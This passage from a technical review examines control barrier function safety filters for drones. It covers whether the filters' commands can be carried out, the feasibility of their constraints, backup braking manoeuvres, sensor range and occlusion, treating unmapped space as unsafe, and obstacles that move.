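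| System | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO-Planner, a conventional planner | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffPhys, a learned policy | 75.0 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Policy with filter | 87.5 | 75.0 | 42.5 | 25.0 |

The filtered policy beat both competitors at every speed. The gap was widest at 5 metres per second, where it succeeded three times as often as DiffPhys. But the systems also differ in their training and in how they point the camera. The group did not test its own policy without the filter in these scenes, so the table cannot show how much of the advantage came from the filter.

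The system's success rate in the harder scenes was almost the same as in the eight earlier ones at 3 metres per second, but much lower at higher speeds. At 5 metres per second it fell from 100 to 75 per cent, and at 9 metres per second 30 of the 40 flights in the harder scenes failed. The group describes the filter as projecting commands onto a "provably safe set", so either most of these failures were not collisions, or the assumptions behind the proof often failed to hold.

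In the real flights, the quadrotor carried an ordinary depth camera and estimated its own position from images and motion sensors. An onboard computer ran the policy 100 times per second and sent its commands to a PX4 autopilot. Indoors, the drone flew back and forth along a 15-metre obstacle course at target speeds of 3, 5 and 7 metres per second, and the group rearranged the obstacles before every flight. They report an exceptionally high success rate for the policy and more collisions for a conventional planner, but give no counts.

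The paper also gives no counts for the forest flights. In the flight it describes, the quadrotor covered more than 35 metres among trees at an average of about 7 metres per second. The software cut off depth readings beyond 7 metres, so at that speed the drone had at most about a second's notice of any tree in its path. The flight shows that a policy trained in simulation can work on real hardware. It is a weaker test of transfer to a harder environment, because the group trained a separate policy for it, with fewer obstacles and a higher speed limit than in the original training. The real sensing and physics were new to the policy, and perhaps the obstacle shapes were too, but the training had accounted for the forest's density.

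### How far each study supports the claim

Naeem and Haque give the better evidence about safety in the strict sense, because they count collisions separately. Their filtered drone hit something in 3 of 200 flights with the speed limit in place. The simulated drone moves at exactly the commanded velocity, so the filter faced far fewer errors in its motion model than it would on a real quadrotor. The remaining sources of trouble (the obstacle estimate, the speed limit and the interval between corrections) were still enough to cause collisions.

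Zhang, Lei and colleagues give the better evidence of the filter's contribution because they flew a trained policy with and without it, 400 times per speed, on a simulated vehicle with inertia and delay. Their results indicate that this filter makes this policy more likely to reach its goal, with the largest gain at 7 metres per second, but does not make success reliable at 7 or 9. The 400 flights are less informative than they appear because they come from only eight scenes, and a layout that traps the drone once may well trap it repeatedly.

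The 99 per cent success rate was for flight among discs in a plane, and the 47.5 per cent rate was for flight at 9 metres per second among solid obstacles. Because the tasks differ, the gap between the two rates is weak evidence about which filter is better.

The two studies also don't show how performance falls as surroundings get harder. Naeem and Haque changed the size of the field and the number of obstacles together, and tested the filter at only one density. Zhang, Lei and colleagues varied the speed in steps but not the density, and their harder scenes differ from the easier ones in several ways. Neither team ran its filter behind a simple controller.

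*The Unified Autonomy Stack* (2026) describes an experiment in which a learned policy and a conventional predictive planner fly in the same detailed simulator, each with and without the same barrier filter. The experiment repeats this comparison at several obstacle densities and with increasing lag between each command and the drone's response. Comparing the policy with the planner behind the same filter measures what learning adds, and comparing filtered with unfiltered runs measures what the filter adds. Increasing the lag shows how quickly the filter's benefit disappears as the drone's behavior departs from the filter's model.

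## Whether the drone can carry out the commands the filter approves

A filter that chooses velocities can approve a speed too high for the drone to stop in time. Suppose the drone is x metres from a wall, and the filter lets it approach at up to 2x metres per second, which is the barrier condition for h = x and α = 2. At 4 metres, the filter allows 8 metres per second. A quadrotor that leans back by 27 degrees brakes at about 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 metres to stop and hits the wall at 4.9 metres per second.

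The barrier theorem is correct, but it applies to a drone without inertia, which slows as soon as the filter lowers the speed limit. A real drone would have to brake at 16 metres per second squared to follow the falling limit from 4 metres away. Naeem and Haque's simulated drone has no inertia either, so their tests could not reveal this problem.

A smaller α helps. With α = 1, the drone may fly at only 4 metres per second at the same distance, and it can stop in 1.6 metres. But beyond 10 metres, the filter again allows speeds too high for the drone to stop in time, unless it also caps the speed.

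### Relative degree, from velocity to torque

The *relative degree* of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears. When h depends only on position, the number depends on the layer of the control chain at which the filter acts:

| Command | What it changes directly | Relative degree |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Position | 1 |
| Acceleration | Velocity | 2 |
| Rotation rates | Tilt, and with it the direction of thrust | 3 |
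| Torques | Rotation rates | 4 |

Total thrust changes the acceleration immediately, so its relative degree is 2 even on a drone whose torques have a relative degree of 4. If h also depends on velocity, every number in the table decreases by one.

When the relative degree is above one, h' does not depend on the command, so the filter cannot enforce h' ≥ −αh directly. A *high-order barrier function* solves this by using higher derivatives of h, up to the first one that depends on the command.

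### The second-order condition for a round obstacle

For an obstacle centred at c with required clearance d, the function h = ‖p − c‖² − d² has these derivatives:

h' = 2(p − c)·v

h'' = 2‖v‖² + 2(p − c)·u

Here v is the drone's velocity and u its commanded acceleration. The second-order condition used by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, h'' + (α₁ + α₂)h' + α₁α₂h ≥ 0, then becomes

2(p − c)·u ≥ −2‖v‖² − 2(α₁ + α₂)(p − c)·v − α₁α₂h

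This is the constraint in Rahmadiansah's filter. The left-hand side measures acceleration away from the obstacle. When the drone is approaching, (p − c)·v is negative, so a faster approach generally requires more braking. The term −2‖v‖² relaxes the requirement, because a drone flying past a round obstacle in a straight line eventually moves away from it without accelerating.

If ρ is the distance to the obstacle's centre, the requirement that ψ = h' + α₁h start at zero or above limits the speed of approach to

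α₁(ρ² − d²)/(2ρ)

In the earlier example, with the drone at (0, 0), the obstacle at (5, 0), d = 2 and both constants equal to 1 per second, the limit is 2.1 metres per second. The velocity filter gave the same number as a limit on the command, which it could change, whereas this limit applies to the speed the drone already has.

Suppose the drone arrives at 6 metres per second and the policy keeps pushing it forward. The second-order condition initially requires braking at only 2.7 metres per second squared. If the drone does exactly what the condition requires from then on, h equals (21 − 39t)e^(−t), which reaches zero after 0.54 seconds. The drone crosses the border at 5.7 metres per second without ever violating the condition.

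Raising both constants to 3 would make 6 metres per second an acceptable starting speed, but the filter would then require braking at 9.9 metres per second squared.

Rahmadiansah's filter starts accounting for an obstacle when the drone comes within 3.5 metres of the obstacle's border. At that distance, his settings allow approach speeds of up to about 4.6 to 4.7 metres per second. His drone was always within this limit when it got that close, but a policy trained in open surroundings might arrive faster.

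### When the vehicle cannot accelerate hard enough

A drone can start at an acceptable speed and still have no permitted command. In the example, ψ is positive at 2 metres per second, but the condition requires braking at 1.1 metres per second squared. If the drone can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the quadratic program has no solution.

Rahmadiansah varied the acceleration limit in a simulated flight past three round obstacles. The reference path ran through the clearance zones, so the filter had to intervene. The limit applies separately to each horizontal direction:

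| Acceleration limit (m/s²) | Steps without a solution | Smallest clearance (m) | Average tracking error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 352 | −1.415 | 0.397 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.826 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.786 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.748 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.747 |

Tracking error is the root-mean-square distance from the reference path. A negative clearance means the drone entered a clearance zone. At the lowest limit, its centre came within 30 centimetres of an obstacle's centre, well inside the obstacle. The filter made almost no difference at this limit, since the unfiltered controller's smallest clearance was −1.421 metres. The run at the lowest limit also had the lowest tracking error, because the drone followed its path into the obstacles.

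A calculation for a flat wall suggests why the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.75. If a drone approaches at speed s and both constants equal α, the condition first takes effect at a distance of 2s/α. The required braking then rises to a peak of αs/e, or about 0.37αs. Rahmadiansah's reference path had a top speed of just under 1 metre per second and his α was 2, so the peak is about 0.72. Halving α would halve the required braking and bring it within the 0.5 limit, but the filter would intervene twice as far from the wall. Round obstacles and glancing approaches change the figures, so this is only a rough explanation.

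The drone may still be able to avoid a collision when the program is infeasible. In the example where the filter requires braking at 1.1 metres per second squared and the drone can manage only 1, full braking would still stop it in 2 metres, and the border is 3 metres away. The drone's next move depends on the fallback. Rahmadiansah's simulation sends the nominal command, trimmed to the acceleration limit, so control returns to the controller that was steering the drone toward the obstacle. Full braking would often be better.

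His theorem assumes a solution exists throughout the flight, and he states that he has not established *recursive feasibility*, the property that a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. The barrier proof works for any policy as long as a permitted command exists, but the policy influences where the drone goes and how fast, and therefore whether it reaches a state with no permitted command. When feasibility is only assumed, the safety of the flight still depends on the policy, which matters when that policy is moved to a new environment.

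### Why separately feasible constraints can conflict

For a single obstacle, Rahmadiansah tests whether the drone can accelerate away from it at least as fast as the barrier condition requires. With several obstacles, a drone that passes this test for each one may still be unable to meet all the conditions at once, because it can accelerate in only one direction at a time.

Put the drone at (0, 0), flying forward at 1.5 metres per second towards two obstacles centred at (3, 2) and (3, −2). Each has d = 2, so their borders meet and there is no gap between them. With both constants equal to 1, the conditions are

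−6u₁ − 4u₂ ≥ 4.5 for the upper obstacle

−6u₁ + 4u₂ ≥ 4.5 for the lower obstacle

Suppose each component of the acceleration can be at most 0.5 metres per second squared in either direction. The drone can satisfy the first condition by braking and swerving down, since (−0.5, −0.5) gives 5, and the second by braking and swerving up. But swerving away from one obstacle means swerving towards the other. Adding the two inequalities cancels u₂ and leaves u₁ ≤ −0.75, so satisfying both conditions at once would take harder braking than the drone can manage.

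The starting condition holds for both obstacles here, so it does not reveal the conflict. Rahmadiansah suggests checking for a common solution with a small linear program before solving the quadratic program. This check detects a conflict but does not prevent it. Denser surroundings make conflicts more likely because the program must handle more obstacles at once.

### A filter that commands thrust and torque

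An acceleration filter relies on lower control layers to tilt the drone. Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* that a large commanded acceleration may require a tilt that these layers cannot track, and that the drone may even flip. Their filter instead sets the thrust and three torques directly, using the full equations for the drone's position, tilt and rotation.

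They start with the same squared-distance function and apply the step that produced ψ four times:

h₁ = h' + k₁h, h₂ = h₁' + k₂h₁, h₃ = h₂' + k₃h₂, h₄ = h₃' + k₄h₃

The constraint is h₄ ≥ 0. The proof also requires h, h₁, h₂ and h₃ to be zero or positive at the start, which restricts the drone's initial position, speed, acceleration and the rate at which its acceleration changes.

Thrust first appears in h₂ and torque only in h₄, which also contains the first and second derivatives of thrust. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the second derivative of thrust as the command and integrate it twice to get the thrust. The resulting constraint is linear in that command and the three torques, so a quadratic program can still handle it.

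The filter was tested in 300 random simulated layouts, 100 each with 12, 20 and 28 obstacles. In every layout, obstacles blocked the straight line to the goal but left another route open. The drone never collided, and it reached the goal in 88, 84 and 89 flights respectively. In the other 39 flights, it stopped at an obstacle's border and stayed there, a known problem with barrier filters called deadlock.

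The result is encouraging, but the filter padded the obstacles generously, by three times the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses the drone. If "collision" means contact with the obstacle itself, as the definition of success suggests, the padding may have prevented some collisions that the barrier alone would not have. Liu and colleagues also infer from the steady success rate that the constraints stayed feasible as the number of obstacles rose. The success rate supports this inference for the layouts tested but does not prove that a solution always exists.

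The group then made three real flights among nine cylindrical obstacles of known size and position. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and the onboard computer ran the filter 250 times a second. The drone reached the goal area each time without contact, and h never became negative. Its lowest value was 0.00311 square metres. Because h is a difference between two squares and every cylinder had a radius of at least 0.3 metres, the drone was then at most about 5 millimetres outside the padded border. The paper gives this distance as about 5.5 centimetres, apparently by taking the square root of h.

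This approach removes the assumption that a separate controller can produce the requested acceleration. But the filter needs the drone's mass and resistance to rotation, and the designer must choose four constants for each type of obstacle. If the drone picks up a load, the filter's model becomes wrong. The nominal commands in these tests came from a conventional predictive controller that ignored the obstacles, so the tests do not show how often a learned policy would drive the filter into an infeasible state.

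### Keeping the simple model and bounding the tracking error

Engineers can also keep a filter based on a simple model of the drone and prove that the drone follows the filter's commands closely enough to stay safe. Such a model is called a *reduced-order model* because it leaves out part of the drone's state, such as its tilt. In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021), the filter computes a safe velocity and a tracking controller follows it.

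Let E be the initial difference between the actual velocity and the safe one, and suppose the controller keeps the difference below Ee^(−λt). If h is the distance to the obstacle's border, the error can make h fall at most that much faster than the barrier condition permits:

h' ≥ −αh − Ee^(−λt)

Solving this inequality shows that h never becomes negative if λ is greater than α and

h(0) ≥ E/(λ − α)

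With α = 1 and λ = 3 per second, a drone with an initial velocity error of 4 metres per second must start at least 2 metres from the border. The controller must correct errors faster than the filter lets the drone approach the border, and the drone needs some distance from the border while the controller corrects them.

The difficulty lies in establishing λ. Molnar and colleagues simulated a vehicle that commands acceleration, with u = −K(v − v_safe) and K = 1 per second. It avoided two obstacles when α was 0.1 or 0.2, but violated the safety condition when α was 0.5 or 1. One might take λ to be K, in which case α = 0.5 should have been safe. However, the controller has no term that anticipates changes in the safe velocity, so it lags behind whenever the limit is falling, and its error does not shrink at rate K. For a vehicle heading straight at a wall, the distance x obeys

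x'' + Kx' + Kαx = 0

Under this equation, the vehicle goes past the wall if α is greater than K/4. With K = 1, the threshold is 0.25, which fits the simulations.

An existing controller's true decay rate is often unknown. *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control* (Shen, Kim and Sloth, 2025) estimates it from recorded motion with a neural network that learns a Lyapunov function, instead of adjusting α by hand. Because the data may miss some errors, the safety condition holds only with a stated probability. The paper tests the method on a robot arm, which doesn't show that it would work on a fast drone.

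Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, extend the approach to a wider range of vehicles and allow some tracking error to persist. One of their examples treats a quadrotor that commands thrust and rotation rates as a point that moves in the plane at a chosen velocity. Their combined barrier is

B = h − V/μ

where V measures the tracking error and μ is a positive constant. A drone that follows its commands poorly must therefore stay farther from the border. If V always decays to zero and the simple model describes the horizontal motion exactly, B never becomes negative once it starts at zero or above. If some error remains, the theorem guarantees only that the drone stays in a slightly larger set, which may extend into the clearance zone.

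A designer can always meet the theorem's condition on the decay rate by making the filter more cautious, which includes lowering α. But a lower α also enlarges the set in which the drone could end up if an error persists. The tracking bound needs to hold only in a certain region around the safe velocity, which helps because no such bound can hold everywhere for a drone with limited thrust. In the opening example, at 4 metres from the wall, no controller limited to an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared could follow a safe velocity that falls at 16 metres per second squared.

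The same gap appears at a lower control layer when the simple model's input is an acceleration command. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) filters a simulated drone's acceleration commands, then converts the result into a thrust and a desired tilt. The guarantee carries over to the full drone if the tilt controller works "well enough".

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) adds limits on the simple model's commands and keeps available an emergency manoeuvre that stays within those limits. The paper tests the method on a four-legged robot and leaves the feasibility of the version that allows for tracking errors to future work.

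### Barriers built from a braking manoeuvre

The 2019 survey's method of building h from an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, also avoids infeasible states, provided that this *backup manoeuvre* stays within the vehicle's limits.

For the wall and a braking limit of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is v²/10, so the barrier is

h_b = x − v²/10

At 4 metres, this permits at most 6.3 metres per second instead of 8. If u is the forward acceleration, then

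h_b' = −v(1 + u/5)

Full braking (u = −5) makes h_b' zero. The barrier condition requires h_b' ≥ −αh_b, so full braking satisfies it whenever h_b is zero or positive. The program therefore always has a solution within the limits if the drone starts in the safe set and the braking model is right. Since h_b depends on speed, the acceleration appears after one differentiation, so no high-order condition is needed.

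The choice of evasive manoeuvre determines which states count as safe. Squires, Konda and colleagues (2021) show this in *Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* with fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air. If the manoeuvre is to keep flying straight, two aircraft approaching head-on count as unsafe at any distance, even when they have ample time to turn. If the manoeuvre is a constant turn, the filter can override two aircraft that would have passed at many times the minimum required distance and send them on a detour that brings them close to that minimum.

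One proposal is to use the filtered controller itself as the next manoeuvre. This never shrinks the safe set and may enlarge it, so a designer can repeat the step. A function trained on simulated encounters speeds this up by predicting the smallest separation. The function can overestimate that separation, so this version loses the strict guarantee.

A backup barrier normally requires proof that the backup manoeuvre ends somewhere the vehicle can stay safely, such as a hover in open space. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) replaces that proof with a sufficiently long simulation. At every control step, the program simulates a chosen policy from the current state and records how close the vehicle comes to violating a constraint. This *policy-based barrier* works with any simulated policy, not only the one that flies the drone, but a poor choice makes the safe set small.

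In simulations of a Segway, a look-ahead of 5 seconds was too short, and the vehicle became unsafe. Ten seconds was enough, and 30 seconds gave almost the same safe set. A designer who applies the method to a different vehicle has to find a suitable look-ahead time again.

The filter also needs the slope of the barrier, which is easy to get wrong. A computer simulates the manoeuvre in small steps, and picking the worst step makes the slope jump when the worst moment moves from one step to the next. Knoedler and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve through the simulated values and find the worst point on the curve.

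To allow for errors in the motion model, the group repeats the simulation with randomly sampled disturbances and keeps the worst result. They tested this on a Crazyflie, which they modeled as a vehicle that commands acceleration, and they treated the mismatch between the model and the real drone as a disturbance. The program simulated 5 seconds of flight under 64 disturbances and ran 100 times per second on a laptop. On six random paths past a round obstacle with α = 5, the version that assumed a perfect model collided every time, while the version with disturbances stayed safe. The version that assumed a perfect model could avoid the obstacle if α was small enough, but the version with disturbances was safe at every α they tried.

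This is good evidence that allowing for model error matters on a real drone but, as Knoedler and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the drone is safe against a disturbance missing from the 64 samples.

### A fallback within the rotors' limits

Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2026), in *FastBridge*, combine a backup manoeuvre with the full quadrotor equations. They first measure how badly an acceleration filter misjudges the drone. If a_cmd is the commanded acceleration and a_real the actual one, then

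actual h' = predicted h' + ∇_v h·(a_real − a_cmd)

where ∇_v h is the slope of h with respect to velocity. The filter checks only the predicted value. When the last term is sufficiently negative, the drone violates the barrier condition even though the filter's command satisfies it.

In simulation, the acceleration error was small below 1 metre per second but grew rapidly with speed. The drone still avoided every obstacle when using the acceleration filter, but it had almost no clearance left, so further error could have caused a collision.

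The group's first remedy is a filter that applies a high-order condition to thrust and torque, using a barrier based on whether the drone's current velocity would carry it into an obstacle. This barrier depends on velocity, so its relative degree for torque is 3 instead of 4. Compared with SAFER-Splat, an existing distance-based filter, the new filter reduced average jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) by 47 per cent and computed its corrections 2.25 times as fast. Where both filters reached the goal, the new filter's paths were 15 per cent longer and took 10 per cent more time. It cannot guarantee a solution within the rotors' limits, so the group built a second filter.

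The second filter simulates a manoeuvre that brakes the drone to a hover. Caps on the manoeuvre's thrust and torques keep all four rotors within their limits from any state. If the quadratic program has no solution, the drone carries out this manoeuvre. Tscholl and colleagues prove that the manoeuvre satisfies the backup barrier condition as long as its simulated path is safe and settles far enough from every obstacle.

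The filter ran on a 0.459-kilogram quadrotor in four flights. A reconstruction from camera images represented the room's contents as 87,356 small ellipsoids, and the filter treated each one as an obstacle. The quadrotor avoided the obstacles in all four flights, with a smallest clearance of 16.7 centimetres. The program had no solution at only one of 4,092 control steps.

The drone was nevertheless outside the certified set at 2.8 per cent of the steps. At those steps, the simulated braking manoeuvre no longer met the conditions of the proof, although the drone had not hit anything. The group attributes this to a command delay of about 80 milliseconds, motors that responded more slowly than modelled, and small corrections by the onboard attitude controller. The extra margin around the ellipsoids was large enough to cover these errors.

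The method also needs considerable equipment and computing power. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position and velocity, and a laptop on the ground ran the filter 20 times per second and sent the commands by Wi-Fi. Braking to a hover is a poor fallback for a drone that must keep moving fast, and the group plans to develop one that preserves speed. They suggest extending the proof to the physical drone by treating the delay and motor errors as a bounded disturbance, but someone would first have to establish the bound.

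## Whether the filter knows where the obstacles are

The safety proof assumes that the filter has accurate positions for the drone and the obstacles. Sensing these positions is more difficult in a harder environment, where obstacles may be closer together, hide one another, be thinner, or move faster. The proof can therefore stop applying after the move, even if the policy still performs well.

### One circle around every detected point

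Naeem and Haque build their single obstacle circle from 24 laser rays spread over 360 degrees. The centre c is the average position of the points the rays hit within a set distance. The radius R is the distance from c to the farthest of these points plus a safety margin, which is 0.5 units in the examples below.

Put the drone at (0, 0), midway between two posts, with one return at (−3, 0) and another at (3, 0). The average of the two is (0, 0), exactly where the drone is, and R is 3.5. The barrier function is

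h = ‖p − c‖² − R² = 0 − 12.25 = −12.25

According to this value the drone is deep inside an obstacle, although both posts are 3 units away. The filter cannot steer it out either, because no velocity, however fast, satisfies the barrier condition. For stationary posts that condition is 2(p − c)·v ≥ −αh. Because p and c coincide, the left-hand side is zero for every velocity v, while the right-hand side is 12.25α.

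When the drone is slightly off the circle's centre, the condition has a solution, but it is dangerous because the filter drives the drone away from the centre and towards the nearer post. At (0.1, 0) with α = 1, the required speed is 61 units per second. Naeem and Haque's test runs without a speed limit had no collisions, so such cases were probably rare there, perhaps because the filter considered only very close returns.

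The estimate can also jump while nothing moves. Suppose the scanner first detects a single point at (4, 0). The circle has a radius of 0.5, and h = 16 − 0.25 = 15.75. A moment later the scanner also detects a point at (0, 4) that it had missed. The centre moves to (2, 2), the radius grows to 3.33, and h falls to 8 − 11.08, or about −3.1, even though the nearest detected point is still 4 units away.

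The barrier proof requires h to change continuously, so it does not cover this jump. With scans a tenth of a second apart, the centre appears to move at about 28 units per second and the radius appears to grow just as fast. Naeem and Haque's condition would then require a top speed of 57 units per second, even though the objects around the drone are stationary.

### One barrier for each point

Giving each return q its own barrier, h = ‖p − q‖² − 0.5², removes both problems. Between the two posts, each barrier equals 8.75. With α = 1, the filter lets the drone move towards either post at up to 1.46 units per second and fly out through the gap at any speed. In the other example, the new return limits upward speed to 1.97 units per second and leaves the forward limit unchanged.

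The margin around each point now has to cover the surface between the points too. If two neighbouring returns on a flat wall are 0.8 units apart, a drone that stays at least 0.5 units from each can still get as close as 0.3 units to the wall halfway between them. If the returns are more than 1 unit apart, it can fly into the wall without violating either barrier.

A modern scanner produces thousands of points, which is a lot of constraints for a small computer. Several groups therefore merge the barriers into one with a *soft minimum*:

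h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κhₙ))

This smooth function, h, is never larger than the smallest hⱼ and at most ln(n)/κ below it, so if h is zero or positive, every individual barrier is too. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025) merged 10,000 points in 3.4 milliseconds on a laptop's CPU and 0.9 milliseconds on its GPU. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses a soft minimum that varies with time. *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024) instead learns a barrier from 32 range readings.

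The soft minimum can bring back the zero slope in a tight gap. The merged barrier has no slope midway between two points, which is harmless while its value is positive. With κ = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the value there becomes negative when both points are less than 0.97 units from the drone. With κ = 10, that happens only below 0.57 units, so a large κ confines the problem to gaps that are barely wide enough.

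Harms and colleagues tested their filter on a 2.58-kilogram quadrotor with a laser scanner. The software divided the surroundings into 20-centimetre cubes and gave the filter the 400 nearest occupied cubes ten times a second. In a cluttered hallway, the drone was commanded to fly forward at 1 metre per second. The filter steered it around and over obstacles until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. In a forest, an operator tried to fly it into trees and the ground. In both flights, the drone stayed at least the required half metre from every mapped obstacle point.

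The merged barrier nevertheless fell slightly below zero in the hallway and often did so in the forest. The group attributes this to modelling errors, changing observations and, in the forest, disturbances such as wind. The soft minimum may also have contributed, because with the group's settings and 400 points, the merged value can be up to 12 units below the smallest individual one. It can therefore be negative while every individual condition holds. The distances in these flights are good evidence that the filter works, but the theorem's guarantee about the merged barrier did not hold throughout.

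### How far ahead the drone must see

An accurate reading is of little use if it comes too late. A drone at speed v travels v·t during a delay of t seconds, and then needs v²/(2a) to stop if it brakes at a. It must therefore detect an obstacle from at least this distance:

range = v·t + v²/(2a)

In the forest flight by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, the software discarded depth readings beyond 7 metres. A delay of 0.08 seconds is plausible, since Tscholl and colleagues allowed for about that much between measuring their drone's state and applying a command. The braking rate of 5 metres per second squared is an assumption.

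| Speed (m/s) | Travel during delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Range needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 2.90 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 4.90 | 5.46 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 8.10 | 8.82 |

A drone that can see 7 metres ahead can stop in time from a speed of up to about 8 metres per second. At 7 metres per second, if the drone needs another 0.2 seconds to tilt back before it can brake, that may add 1.4 metres to its stopping distance, leaving only 14 centimetres for its body and any safety margin. With harder braking, at 6.5 metres per second squared, it could just stop from 9 metres per second.

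Swerving may need less room than braking. Moving sideways by a distance y at acceleration a takes √(2y/a) seconds. At 9 metres per second, a drone that has to move 1 metre sideways to miss a tree flies 5.7 metres forward while doing so. With the delay included, it has to see the tree from 6.4 metres away, which is within the sensor's range. This forward distance grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the advantage of swerving increases as the drone flies faster. But swerving works only if there is free space beside the obstacle, so the drone has to brake in front of a long wall or a dense row of trunks.

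### Obstacles that produce no reading

A barrier for each sensor point protects the drone only from objects that the sensor detects. With 24 rays, neighbouring rays are 15 degrees apart, and an object narrower than about a quarter of its distance can fit between them. A ray is certain to hit a pole half a unit wide only when the drone is within 1.9 units of it. A denser sensor leaves smaller gaps between rays, but the filter may then have to discard points to save computing time. The filter in *Embedded Safe Reactive Navigation for Multirotors Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (Misyats, Harms and colleagues, 2025) keeps about 100 points, choosing the nearest one in each angular sector. If the sensor detects a thin pole close to the drone, the filter is therefore likely to keep a point on it.

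A camera also misses everything outside its field of view. Misyats and colleagues point out that a drone without a map cannot be completely safe under arbitrary motion if its field of view is narrower than 180 degrees. A drone flying straight ahead initially gets closer to every point within 90 degrees of its direction of travel. If its camera covers only 45 degrees to either side, some of those points are out of view.

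Their filter adds constraints that keep the drone's horizontal direction of travel inside the camera's view. These constraints have slack and assume that the drone tilts only a little, so they reduce but don't eliminate the risk of hitting something unseen. The filter also has no memory, so a drone can fly past a pole, lose sight of it and then drift sideways into it.

*Occlusion*, in which one object hides another, shortens the sensor's useful range. Suppose a drone rounds the corner of a building at 7 metres per second and finds a parked van 3 metres ahead. It needs 5.46 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time. The sensor has a range of 7 metres, but the building hid the van until the drone rounded the corner, so the filter did not slow the drone down earlier. Dense surroundings contain more such corners, so a speed that was safe in a sparse field may be too high in a crowded one.

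### Treating unmapped space as unsafe

With a map, a filter can keep track of obstacles that have left the view and distinguish space the sensors have found empty from space they have never observed. Zhou, Papatheodorou and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Barrier-Aided Teleoperation with Visual-Inertial SLAM for Safe MAV Navigation in Complex Environments*, built such a filter for a drone steered by a person. The drone uses onboard cameras to map its surroundings and estimate its position on the map at the same time, a process called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

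The map gives each point a probability of being occupied. Points below 0.5 are free, points above 0.5 are occupied, and points at exactly 0.5 are unmapped. Only free space counts as safe. The barrier function h is the distance to the nearest edge of free space, capped at half a metre, and it is negative in occupied or unmapped space.

This rule deals with the hidden van by counting unmapped space as unsafe, just like occupied space. If the map is accurate and no obstacle moves, new observations can only turn unmapped space into free or occupied space. Discovering an obstacle therefore never shrinks the safe set, and h falls only when the drone moves. The filter treats the edge of the visible space as a wall. A filter that also accounted for braking would slow the drone before the corner so that it could stop within the space it had seen.

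Zhou and colleagues allow for error in the drone's motion by assuming that it ends each control step within a distance ε of where their model predicts. They set ε to 0.1 metres in simulation and 0.2 in real flight. In one step, the filter lets the drone reduce h by at most 45 per cent of its current value, minus ε. If the drone tracks its commands perfectly, the filter lets it get no closer to an edge than ε/0.45, which is 22 centimetres in simulation and 44 in real flight. This allowance does not cover errors in the map, such as a wall drawn 30 centimetres too far away.

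In nine simulated trials across three environments, the operator's commands were unsafe at 11 to 88 time steps per trial. With the filter, no steps were unsafe, and h never fell below 5 centimetres. These figures apparently rely on the filter's own map, so they would not account for an obstacle missing from that map. The group also flew a real drone in four set-ups, including under a low bridge, using only onboard sensors and computing.

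A strict ban on entering unmapped space hinders a drone that has to explore. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses one barrier for obstacles and another for the *frontier*, the border between mapped and unmapped space. The drone's centre must stay at least 0.35 metres from both. Where much of the surrounding area is unmapped, the filter lets the drone approach the frontier only slowly, but the minimum distance stays the same.

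The frontier barrier is

h₂ = tanh(2(φ − 0.35))

where φ is the distance to the frontier in metres, negative in unmapped space. The function tanh keeps h₂ between −1 and 1 without changing its sign. In three real flights, with speed capped at 0.2 metres per second, the drone touched nothing. But the lowest values of h₂ were −0.42, −0.97 and −0.72. Converted back into distances, these put the drone about 12 centimetres from the frontier in one flight, and 74 and 10 centimetres inside unmapped space in the other two.

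Under the group's theorem this should not happen, but the proof treats the map as fixed and assumes that the drone starts in the safe set. A map that grows during flight can change h₂ even while the drone hovers. Paudel and colleagues warn that SLAM errors can misplace the frontier. A drone with only a forward-facing camera may also start with unmapped space close behind it. The flights are weak evidence for the frontier guarantee, because the drone flew at walking pace or below in an open hall, which may explain the lack of contact as much as the filter does. The obstacle barrier also fell below zero in one flight, when an obstacle was 25 centimetres from the centre of the drone, which has a radius of 22 centimetres.

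### Obstacles that move at an unknown speed

Both map-based filters assume a static world. When something moves, a point that was free can become occupied, and the safe set can shrink around a hovering drone.

Suppose a person walks towards a drone at 1 metre per second. The drone's filter requires a clearance of 2 metres and treats the person as stationary. Its barrier function is h = ρ² − 4, where ρ is the distance in metres between the drone and the person. With α = 1, the filter makes the drone retreat only after the person has come within 2 metres. The drone backs away faster as the distance shrinks, and matches the person's speed at 1.24 metres. The person is then 76 centimetres inside the required clearance, although the drone has satisfied the filter's barrier condition throughout.

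A designer could assume that every obstacle might approach at 1 metre per second. The condition then requires the drone to start retreating when the person is 3.24 metres away, which keeps the person out of the zone. But the filter needs much more space. If two people stand on opposite sides of the drone, less than 6.5 metres apart, the drone must retreat from both at once, so the filter permits no command, even if neither person is moving.

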